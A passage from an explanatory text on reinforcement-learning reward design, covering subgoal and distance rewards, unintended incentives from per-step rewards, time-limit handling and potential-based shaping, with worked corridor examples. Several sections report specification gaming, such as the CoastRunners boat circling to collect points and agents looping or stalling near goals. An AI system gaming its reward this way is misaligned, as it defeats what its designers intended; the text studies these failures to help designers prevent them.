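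They then returned to the 60-cell corridor, with γ = 0.95, and placed a subgoal in every third cell. When every subgoal had a reward of −0.7, with −1 for other cells and +1 for the goal, a Q-learner learned more slowly than with no subgoals, where the reward was −1 per step and +1 at the goal. The subjective discounts fit this result, at 0.951 with equal subgoal rewards and 0.924 with no subgoals. The linear program chose subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal. With these, the subjective discount fell to 0.823, and the Q-learner learned faster than with either of the other reward functions.

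A robot that has just passed a subgoal is one step from it and two steps from the next. If both subgoals give the same reward, the robot gets it sooner by going back. Giving larger rewards for subgoals closer to the goal offsets the advantage of going back.

The intermediate rewards are negative because the robot receives a cell's reward every time it enters that cell, so positive rewards could make it worthwhile to go back and forth. If every cell before the goal gives a negative reward, the robot can stop losing reward only by reaching the goal.

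Finally, the program assigned a separate reward to every cell, producing a jagged series of negative values with a subjective discount of 0.213. The jagged shape lets the reward increase sharply from one cell to the next while staying within the permitted range. Sowerby and colleagues compared it with another reward that also varied from cell to cell and had the same best policy, but an action gap close to zero. The Q-learner did much worse with this second reward.

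Designers can use the linear program only if they know the correct action in every state and the effect of every action, in which case they have little need for reinforcement learning. The program is useful instead for explaining why some rewards work better than others, though the evidence comes from small tasks with one simple algorithm.

### Comparisons in robotics and control

The largest benefit from a distance reward comes where random success is extremely rare. Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to move their tips to a target anywhere within reach, in episodes of 125 steps. They compared three rewards:

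- 1 for each step on the target and 0 otherwise
- the same reward plus a term that rose steadily as the arm came closer
- a reward of exp(−20d), where d is the distance in metres, which rises steeply near the target

With a target size of one centimetre, a random policy succeeded in 0.006% of episodes and needed about 2 million steps to earn its first reward. Learners trained with the sparse reward failed. Both distance rewards worked, and the steep one led to faster learning and more precise movements. When Weihing and Eivazi added an obstacle and a penalty for approaching it, the mixed reward did slightly better. Learning took a little longer with it, but the resulting policies had 1.5% fewer collisions of the arm with itself and 1% fewer with the obstacle.

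The failure of the sparse reward is compatible with the result from Vasan and colleagues, although Weihing and Eivazi present the two as contradictory. One hit in 2 million steps is about 0.01 hits per 20,000 steps, a thousandth of the rate that Vasan and colleagues considered sufficient.

The crystal-alignment task is at the other extreme. Oppliger and colleagues compared the rewards on simulated cubic crystals, with five runs for each, and the step penalty only delayed learning. A cubic crystal has six equivalent target directions, and with a tolerance of five degrees, about 1.1% of all orientations count as success. The learner could therefore find the target by chance, even without the angle reward.

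#### When the distance reward did worse

Drone racing shows how a distance reward can fail. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared a reward for each reduction in distance to the next gate with one they call sparse. The sparse reward gave 5 or 10 for passing a gate and up to 50 for a lap, so it was really a series of subgoal bonuses. They trained single drones in simulation on two tracks, with and without obstacles, and tested each policy in 50 runs of three laps.

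| Track | Distance reward: runs completed | Average lap | Gate bonuses: runs completed | Average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | – | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | – | 0% | 10.08 s |

The distance reward produced faster drones on the open tracks, but its policies did not complete a single lap when there were obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues had placed the obstacles so that a drone had to move away from the next gate before it could reach it, and the reward penalised that movement. A drone that completed the detour would have regained the lost reward, but the penalty came first, and during training the drone apparently never got far enough to regain it.

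The gate bonuses did not penalise the detour, but they were not enough on the complex track either. Training against an opponent with the same bonuses helped there, and policies trained this way won 91% of their simulated races on average. Adding competition to the distance reward did not help, and those policies still failed when there were obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues credit competition with widening the range of behaviour the drones tried, which means the reward was only part of the difficulty.

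#### Learned measures of progress

If designers cannot write down a measure of progress, they can train a model to estimate it. *DenseReward* (2026) adds such an estimate to the reward for completing simulated manipulation tasks, and scales it so that its total over an episode is comparable to the success reward. PPO then performed as well as or better than it did with the success reward alone. The policy had already learned from demonstrations before PPO training, so it probably succeeded often enough for the sparse success reward to be informative.

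*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) instead uses an existing vision-language model, one trained on both images and text, only to judge whether the robot has completed the task. On difficult tasks learned from scratch, it reports better results than methods that train a model to score progress. This suggests that a reliable judgement of success can be more useful than a detailed but less reliable estimate of progress.

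### Conditions for adding an intermediate reward

An intermediate reward is most useful when an untrained learner has little chance of succeeding by accident. The designer can check this with the count that Vasan and colleagues used. If hits are common, an added reward may still shorten training, but it can also make the final policy worse, as it did for their simulated arm. If hits are very rare, the learner needs some form of help, but not necessarily from the reward. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) describes robot tasks that PPO can learn with dense rewards but not with sparse ones, and reports that guidance from a trained policy improved learning from sparse rewards on all six tasks tested.

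Subgoal bonuses suit tasks in which the designer knows some events on the best route. Each bonus should be available only once per episode, and the subgoals should be close enough together for the learner to get from one to the next by chance. A bonus is most useful at a bottleneck that the learner would otherwise rarely pass, such as the laser crossings that Molinghen and Lenaerts rewarded. If there are several routes, the goal reward must be large enough to outweigh the extra bonuses on the longer ones.

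A distance reward needs a measure of progress that accounts for obstacles. Straight-line distance works for an arm in open space or a drone on a clear track, but it can mislead the learner when the route to the goal first leads away from it. Measuring the length of the shortest passable route avoids this problem, as the section on shaping rewards explains, but the designer must then know the map.

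When one learner trains on many tasks, dense rewards may differ in scale from task to task. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), these differences make values harder to learn, and methods that correct for them help more with dense rewards than with sparse ones.

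## How per-step rewards create incentives the designer did not intend

Per-step rewards can speed up learning, but they also affect how long it is worth staying in an episode and which states are worth visiting before it ends. An agent may then get a higher return by circling, waiting or giving up than by reaching the goal. Designers can find many of these unintended incentives before training by comparing the return of the intended behaviour with the returns of a few such alternatives.

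### Loops

A loop is a series of steps that brings the learner back to where it began. If one lap takes k steps and its discounted rewards add up to L, repeating it forever gives

L + γᵏL + γ²ᵏL + … = L / (1 − γᵏ)

Looping earns the learner more than finishing if this is greater than the return from going to the goal. When γ is close to 1, the divisor is close to zero, so even a small positive L can be enough.

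Suppose the corridor robot receives 0.1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and 1 for arriving. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal returns 1.87, but walking to cell 9 and then stepping forever between cells 8 and 9 returns 5.41. Finishing would give the higher return only if the reward per step were below about 0.02. A penalty of 0.1 for each step away also solves the problem, because going back and forth then returns only 0.82.

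Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a simulated rider to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the rider about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it 60 metres away again. If only the approach earns a reward, eleven laps earn more, before discounting, than riding straight to a goal 600 metres away.

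*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based. The next section explains the paper's remedy.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of an agent repeating a loop to collect reward. The agent was trained on the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

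*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. However, OpenAI used the game's score in place of the task metric and gave no separate reward for finishing, so it is at least as accurate to call the score a badly chosen task reward. The loop depended on the targets coming back, because if each had given points only once, the lagoon would soon have had none left to collect.

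Language models can also create unintended incentives when they write per-step rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write shaping rewards for small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

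A reward of 0.02 for each forward move can add up to about as much as the maximum task reward of 1. An agent walking round a two-by-two square moves forward on every second step, and with γ = 0.99, as in the experiment, those small rewards are worth about 1 in total if it never stops. The agent receives the reward for finishing only once, and discounting reduces it further.

### Stopping just short of the goal

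A robot can also earn reward by staying in one place, which is a loop of a single step. Suppose the robot's reward on each step in the corridor is its cell number divided by 10, and the episode ends at the goal. The robot can then earn 0.8 or 0.9 per step indefinitely by waiting near the goal, but it earns 1 only once if it finishes.

Rewarding the change in progress instead of the level mostly removes this incentive, but not entirely. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to estimate from several camera views how much of a manipulation task a robot had completed. Call this estimate Φ, running from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The obvious reward is Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Added up over an endless episode, with discounting, it comes to

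−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is fixed by the starting state. The rest is what the robot would receive if each step gave a small reward proportional to the progress reached so far. Tan and colleagues argue that this encourages the robot to find a state with high progress and stay there.

In tests on three real-world tasks, policies trained without potential-based shaping stopped at "good-enough" states and succeeded 41.3% of the time. Potential-based shaping, which multiplies the next state's potential, Φ, by the discount factor γ, raised the success rate to 85.0%.

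The formula only partly explains this. Completing the task brings Φ to 1, so a robot certain to succeed would do better by finishing than by waiting at 0.9. Waiting becomes attractive when the last move is risky. Suppose success would raise progress from 0.9 to 1, but failure would permanently lower it to 0.3, perhaps because the part rolls off the table. With the progress reward alone, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 86% of the time. Adding a reward of 1 for completion lowers this threshold to about 35%. With only a completion reward, any chance of success would be worth taking.

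A policy early in training is unlikely to succeed at a precise insertion 35% of the time, let alone 86%. The robots may therefore have stopped both because the reward favoured caution and because they were not yet skilled enough for the last step to be worth trying.

### Rewards for staying alive

Loops depend on where the learner goes. A constant added to the reward on every step, called a reward offset, has no connection with any particular place, but it can still change the best policy. Over an episode of T steps, an offset b adds

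b + γb + γ²b + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on the episode's length. If every episode has the same length, the constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. If the learner can influence when the episode ends, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

In the corridor with a goal reward of 1, a robot that arrives on step T has a return of

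γᵀ⁻¹ + b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) + γᵀ⁻¹ × [1 − γb/(1 − γ)]

On the right-hand side, only γᵀ⁻¹ depends on the time of arrival, and it shrinks as T grows. When the expression in square brackets is positive, the robot should arrive as early as possible. When it is negative, the robot should arrive as late as possible, or never. The change comes at

b = (1 − γ)/γ

which is about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. With a bonus of 0.02 per step, going straight to the goal returns 1.10 and never arriving returns 2.00.

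This threshold depends on the discount factor but not on the length of the corridor. With γ = 0.999 it falls to about 0.001, and without discounting any positive bonus makes an endless episode better than finishing. A designer who raises γ so that the learner plans further ahead may therefore make a previously harmless bonus large enough that the learner does better by never finishing. Rescaling rewards to a fixed range can also add a constant to every reward without the designer noticing, as a later section explains.

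In simulated walking tasks, designers often deliberately include a bonus for each step the robot stays upright. The standard hopper, a one-legged robot, earns this bonus as well as a reward for moving forward, and its episode ends if it falls. Without the bonus, the hopper might score well by throwing itself forward and falling. The bonus gives it an incentive to learn balance first.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how much an agent can learn from a per-step bonus alone. They studied adversarial imitation learning, in which the agent copies an expert without seeing the task reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. One common choice of reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

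In one experiment, an untrained discriminator gave D = 0.5 for every step, so the reward was a positive constant and contained no information about the expert. The hopper trained on this reward still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The standard hopper task gives a reward of 1 for each upright step, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a hopper that stood still would score about the same. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward has captured anything about the expert.

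The same kind of reward is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator comparing the two gives these rewards, with logarithms to base 10:

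| Step | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| State 2 to the goal | 2/3 | 0.477 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.773 and the detour has a return of 1.059. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as unlike the expert, but the lowest reward it can give is zero, so the learner is not penalised for going back and can then collect the reward for the first step again.

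In another test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. Trained with this reward, the arm completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour, even with 600 human demonstrations. It learned quickly once the reward at the end of the episode was corrected.

### Penalties and early endings

A negative offset encourages the learner to finish sooner, which is helpful if the goal is the only way to end an episode. Suppose the corridor robot has a third action in cell 0 that drops it into a pit. The pit ends the episode and gives no reward. If each step costs c, including the last one, the two options return:

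Goal: 0.914 − 9.56c

Pit: −c

The pit is better when c is above about 0.107. In a corridor twice as long, the threshold is 0.048, because the robot is penalised for more steps and the goal reward is discounted more heavily. The table gives the returns in the original corridor for several offsets.

| Offset per step | Straight to the goal | Never finishing | Into the pit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
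| +0.02 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.02 | Never finishing |
| +0.005 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.005 | Goal |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | Goal |
| −0.05 | 0.44 | −5.00 | −0.05 | Goal |
| −0.2 | −1.00 | −20.00 | −0.2 | Pit |

A reward of −1 per step with nothing extra at the goal also fails here, although it ranks policies correctly in the ordinary corridor. Falling into the pit gives a return of −1, while reaching the goal gives −9.56. To make the goal better, the designer would have to add a penalty of more than 8.56 for falling in. A crash penalty in a driving or flying task must likewise exceed the negative reward the learner would avoid by ending the episode early. Penalties for particular actions create a related incentive to do nothing, which the section after next covers.

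Imitation learning has this problem too. Another common reward, log D, is never positive, so each step either lowers the return or leaves it unchanged. Kostrikov and colleagues report that it leads to collapse in tasks that need a survival bonus. A third reward, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training because the discriminator can easily tell an untrained learner from the expert. Learners then commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. A reward function can thus favour early endings for part of training even if its final version would not.

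*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the effect of positive rewards "survival bias" and the effect of negative rewards "termination bias". Both arise because the learner implicitly receives zero on every step after a terminal state, which is worse than a positive reward per step and better than a negative one. If the constant offset b continued forever after the episode ended, it would add b/(1 − γ) to every policy's return and the bias would disappear.

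Kostrikov and colleagues' correction follows this reasoning. They represent the end of an episode as a state the learner never leaves, and train the discriminator to assign that state a reward. If the expert's episodes end there, the learner receives credit for ending there too. This works less well if an episode can end in several ways. The 2020 paper points out that only some endings may mean success, and treating them alike can hinder learning. In the corridor, the pit and the goal would need different rewards.

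### Time limits treated as true endings

The way a program handles time limits can also mislead the learner. Q-learners and many others use their own estimate for the next state to update the current one, which is called bootstrapping. The target for the estimate is

r + γV(next state) if the episode continues

r if the episode has ended

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that programs commonly use the second formula when the time limit ends an episode, even if the task could have continued.

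The direction of the error depends on the sign of the rewards. Suppose the corridor robot loses 1 per step and time runs out just as it moves from cell 3 to cell 4. The first formula gives a target of −6.79, because the robot still has six steps to go, while the second gives −1. The second formula therefore makes cell 3 look much better than it is. When rewards are positive, it makes states look worse than they are. A walker that could earn 1 per step forever has a value of 100 when γ = 0.99, but its target at the cut-off is 1, as if it had fallen over.

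If the learner cannot see the clock, it gets both kinds of target for the same state and settles on a mixture. Pardo and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move cost 1, staying put cost nothing, and episodes lasted at most three steps. A Q-learner that treated the time limit as an ending and could not see the clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. The correct behaviour depends on whether the limit belongs to the task:

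- If the task really ends after three steps, the learner needs to know how much time remains. Given this information, it went to the nearest goal when it could reach it and otherwise stayed put.
- If the limit only restarts training from a new position, the learner should bootstrap at the cut-off. It then learned to go for the larger reward, even from cells that were too far away for a single training episode.

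The difference was large in the hopper task. A hopper that was given the remaining time learned to leap forward just before the end of a 300-step episode, gaining distance but falling. This is the best policy if the episode really ends there, but a bad one if the robot has to keep going. A hopper trained in 200-step episodes with bootstrapping at the cut-off could keep going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

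One hopper, trained without discounting (γ = 1) and without the remaining time as an input, learned to stand still and collect the bonus for being alive. Moving forward would have earned more, so the bonus did not make standing still the best policy. Pardo and colleagues found that conflicting targets often badly destabilised training without discounting, and standing still was probably a safe way to keep earning some reward.

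A survival bonus can also lead an agent to put off finishing until a real deadline. If the corridor robot gets 0.02 per step and has exactly 100 steps, its best policy is to wait and enter the goal on the last one. This returns 1.64, compared with 1.27 for never arriving and 1.10 for going straight there. The robot would succeed in every episode, so a designer who measured only the success rate would miss the problem.

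### A wrong reward or a stuck learner

A learner may behave strangely even when the best policy under the reward is the one the designer wanted, because it may fail to find that policy. In the corridor with the pit, a step penalty of 0.05 makes the goal clearly better than the pit for a robot that walks straight to the goal. But a robot that avoids the pit and then moves left or right at random takes about 110 steps on average, so the pit is better for it whenever the penalty is above about 0.008. Between 0.008 and 0.107, walking straight to the goal is still the best policy, but an untrained learner that moves at random can get a higher return by jumping into the pit. If it jumps every time, it will never learn to walk straight.

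In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. At each step of a 150-step episode, the arm received 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it in the air, and 1 once the bricks were stacked. With these rewards, the arm learned to grasp the brick but got no further. Popov and colleagues also describe an arm that would not stack because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

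Suppose 100 steps remain when the arm lifts the brick. Holding it until the end earns 25. Trying to stack it takes ten steps without reward, then earns 90 if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. A beginner that succeeds less often than that should hold on to the brick.

Two changes helped. Popov and colleagues added a reward that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm brought the held brick closer to its place on the other one, and the arm learned the full task. Separately, they started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, and some learners then solved the task even when rewarded only for grasping and stacking. The second change left the reward as it was, so its success suggests that the reward had not favoured holding the brick over stacking it.

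A designer can also compare returns by scoring the intended behaviour with the training reward. In the boat race, OpenAI reports that circling scored higher than was possible by completing the course normally, so the reward was at fault. In the stacking task, a successful stack scores higher than holding the brick, so the learner was stuck. The drones in the previous section that could not get round obstacles were probably stuck too. The comparison is not conclusive, because even when the intended behaviour outscores the learned one, a behaviour that nobody has tried may outscore both.

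Sometimes the reward is wrong and the learner also fails to find the best policy under it. While designing their rewards, Popov and colleagues found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. If the reward per step was still four times as large for stacking as for grasping, as in the final design, flipping was not the best policy, and a better learner would have moved on to stacking.

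Checking for high returns with low success can catch some of these problems but does not distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues ran a short trial of each generated reward and raised a warning if the average return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The language model then revised the reward. This rule can catch an agent walking in circles, but it can also flag one that is collecting useful intermediate rewards but has not yet reached the goal. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the warning raised the success rate from 71% to 100% on a task with a key and a corridor. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had led the language model to change rewards that were working.

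A stuck learner may need more exploration, easier starting positions, a smoother reward or just a better algorithm, but none of these corrects a reward whose best policy is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a stronger algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find an intricate way to exploit a small error in the reward that a weaker one would have missed.

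## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A learner can collect reward by going in circles if it gains more shaping reward on each lap than it loses. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and rewards the learner for changes in potential, so the learner loses by retreating from the goal what it gained by approaching it. The idea of shaping goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals in complex behaviour by guiding them through simple steps. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus published a result in 1975 much like the modern theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result again in 1999 for reinforcement learning and added a partial converse.

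### The theorem

Let R be the task reward, and suppose the learner receives R + F, where

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is best under R + F, where F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), exactly when it is best under R. This holds for any bounded Φ and any transition probabilities if γ is below 1 and episodes never end. Φ can be a good or poor estimate of progress, or even a fixed random number for each state. In tasks that end, Φ must also be zero in every terminal state.

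Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle on a row of four places, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Moving to a neighbouring place in either direction gives a reward of −1, and moving from the fourth place to the goal gives 100, so a direct ride from the first place returns 97 without discounting. To encourage the rider, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the three forward moves before the goal, which raises the return of a direct ride to 106. But each of these moves now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so every round trip between neighbouring places gains 1, and the rider can collect any amount of reward by going back and forth.

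Basing the added reward on a potential Φ removes the problem. Suppose Φ is 0, 3, 6 and 9 in the four places and 9 at the goal. A forward move still gives 2, but a backward move now gives −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping. A direct ride again returns 106, which is the original 97 plus 9, the difference in potential between the goal and the first place. Every other route to the goal gains the same 9.

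The corridor robot can use the same method with discounting. Let Φ be the cell number divided by 10, and zero at the goal. A step right from cell 5 then gives 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.094, and a step left gives −0.104, so the robot gets information about direction on every step. Stepping back and forth forever returned more than finishing when the robot got a plain bonus for each step towards the goal. With the potential, walking to cell 9 and then stepping back and forth forever returns 0, while finishing returns 0.914, the same as without shaping. The last step gives 1 from the task and −0.9 from shaping, which cancels the earlier shaping rewards after discounting.

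Many designers instead reward the current value of Φ at each step, which can make it worthwhile to wait near the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of humanoid robots, contrasts this direct shaping with potential-based shaping, which rewards improvements in Φ, for a reward that encourages the robot to track a target. If the corridor robot waited in cell 9, potential-based shaping would subtract 0.009 from its reward at each step. Doubling Φ would double the incentive to wait under direct shaping but leave the best policy unchanged under potential-based shaping.

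### Two proofs

The shortest proof adds up the shaping rewards of one episode. With discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. The sum collapses like a folding telescope, and after T steps it is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, because γᵀ shrinks to zero and Φ is bounded. If the episode ends in a terminal state with Φ = 0, the first term is exactly zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The learner cannot influence the starting state, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank.

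The other proof, which Klassen sets out, works one step at a time. Let Q* be the action value under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

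The first three terms in the expectation are the shaped reward. The quantity Q* − Φ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1 that equation has only one bounded solution, so

Q* with shaping = Q* without shaping − Φ(s)

In cell 5 of the corridor, the value of stepping right is 0.961 and the value of stepping left is 0.941. Shaping lowers both by the same amount, to 0.461 and 0.441, because Φ depends on the cell and not on the action. Stepping right is therefore still better by 0.02.

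The identity also holds for the values of any other policy, so shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. A near-optimal policy therefore falls short of the best one by the same amount with or without shaping. This matters in practice because learners rarely find the exact best policy.

### What the converse claims

The 1999 paper also calls the potential-based form necessary, in the sense that "any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies" unless the designer knows more about the task. Any bonus that is not potential-based leads the learner to a worse policy for some combination of environment and task reward, but it can still be harmless for the designer's own environment and reward.

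In the corridor, for example, a reward of 0.1 for each step towards the goal and −0.1 for each step away leaves the direct walk as the best policy, but no potential produces this reward. A round trip from cell 5 to cell 4 and back gives a total of −0.001 after discounting, which requires Φ(5) to be about 0.05, but a round trip from cell 5 to cell 6 and back gives 0.001, which requires Φ(5) to be about −0.05.

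The bonus leaves the best policy unchanged here only because the goal reward is so large. Suppose arriving gave a reward of −0.05 instead of 1. The best policy would then be to stay away from the goal, but the 0.1 bonus for the last step would make arriving worthwhile. A bonus based on a potential would leave the best policy unchanged whatever the goal reward.

The original proof of the converse assumed that the designer could not rule out any transition, so each state might lead to every other. Designers usually know more than this, for instance that a robot cannot jump from cell 2 to cell 7. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proved that the converse still holds when the designer knows which transitions are possible. It represents the task as a graph of these transitions and requires only that, wherever a state can lead to two different states, different actions can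 lead to them. The corridor meets this condition. Knowing which transitions are possible is therefore not enough to make other bonuses safe for every task reward. The designer must also know something about the reward, or about how likely each transition is.

### The potential at the end of an episode

When episodes end, the term γᵀΦ(last state) no longer vanishes by itself. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example in which this changes the best policy. From a state with potential 0, the learner can go to either of two terminal states. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the learner chooses the second whenever γ is above about 0.1.

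Setting Φ to zero in both terminal states solves this, because the final step then cancels the potential the learner still holds. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero, but the learner then keeps the potential of the state before the last, and differences in potential between such states can mislead it in the same way.

If there is a single terminal state, every policy reaches it and there is no discounting, then giving that state a non-zero potential does not change which policy is best. This is why the bicycle example works with a potential of 9 at the goal. With discounting, the last term is γᵀ × 9, which is larger for shorter episodes.

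The same rule gives a safe way to add a constant reward per step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that a constant offset is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential, except at terminal states. Suppose Φ = −2 in every non-terminal cell of the corridor, with γ = 0.99. Each ordinary step then adds a shaping reward of 0.02, and the step that ends the episode adds 2. The discounted sum of these shaping rewards is exactly 2, however long the episode lasts. An offset of 0.02 without the final reward made it better never to reach the goal. With the final reward, going straight to the goal returns 2.914, compared with 2 for never reaching it.

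Grześ also requires a potential of zero where a time limit stops an episode. This is right if the task itself ends there, but a learner that bootstraps at the cut-off should keep the usual potential, because its value estimate for the next state is already lower by that state's potential.

### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that changing a Q-learner's starting estimates can have the same effect as potential-based shaping. The paper compares a Q-learner that starts with estimates of zero and receives shaping rewards with one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for each action in a state s. If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their estimates.

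Suppose both robots step right from cell 5 for the first time. The shaped learner's estimate was 0 and it received 0.094, so its error is 0.094. The other learner's estimate was 0.5. Its estimates in cell 6 are 0.6, so its target is 0.99 × 0.6, or 0.594, and its error is also 0.094. If they step left, both errors are −0.104. The two learners always change their estimates by equal amounts, so the gap between their estimates remains Φ(s) throughout training.

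They also behave alike, provided they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Φ(s) shifts all the estimates in a state by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison. Almost all common selection rules work this way, including ε-greedy, in which the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one.

A designer whose learner keeps a table of estimates can therefore initialise the table with Φ instead of shaping the reward. Shaping is more useful with a neural network, whose starting outputs are hard to set. Wiewiora also warned that, because of this equivalence, a badly chosen potential can slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. On goal-reaching tasks, a learner whose starting estimates are too low can need exponential time to find the goal, while one that starts with high estimates needs only polynomial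 time in deterministic environments.

#### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential Φ is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, shaping makes the value of every state under the best policy zero. The best action in each state then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a lower one, so a learner that looked only at the next reward would choose correctly. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate of V*.

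Ng, Harada and Russell tested such estimates in grids where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The grids had no walls, so counting steps gave the true shortest distance. Each step gave a reward of −1. They set Φ to minus the number of steps to the goal divided by 0.8, since an attempted move makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress, and they also tried half this potential. In another grid, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) says that shaping greatly improved training efficiency in these early grid experiments.

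#### Matching the potential to the starting estimates

Even V* can fail as a potential if the learner's starting estimates do not fit it. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. A Q-learner that started with estimates of 0 soon learned to reach the goal, though its performance took much longer to settle. Learners that started with estimates of 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps.

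The reason lies in the first few updates. With estimates of 1, every action turns out worse than expected, including the best one, so the learner has to try all of them, perhaps several times. With estimates of −1, a bad action can turn out better than expected, and the learner then repeats it instead of trying others. In general, the first update raises an estimate only if

R + F > (1 − γ) × starting estimate

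Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ changes the reward on every step by b, except on the last step of an episode. They choose

b = (1 − γ) × starting estimate − usual task reward per step

so that steps to a higher potential raise the estimate and other steps lower it. In a grid with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, they tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the matching value of b led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

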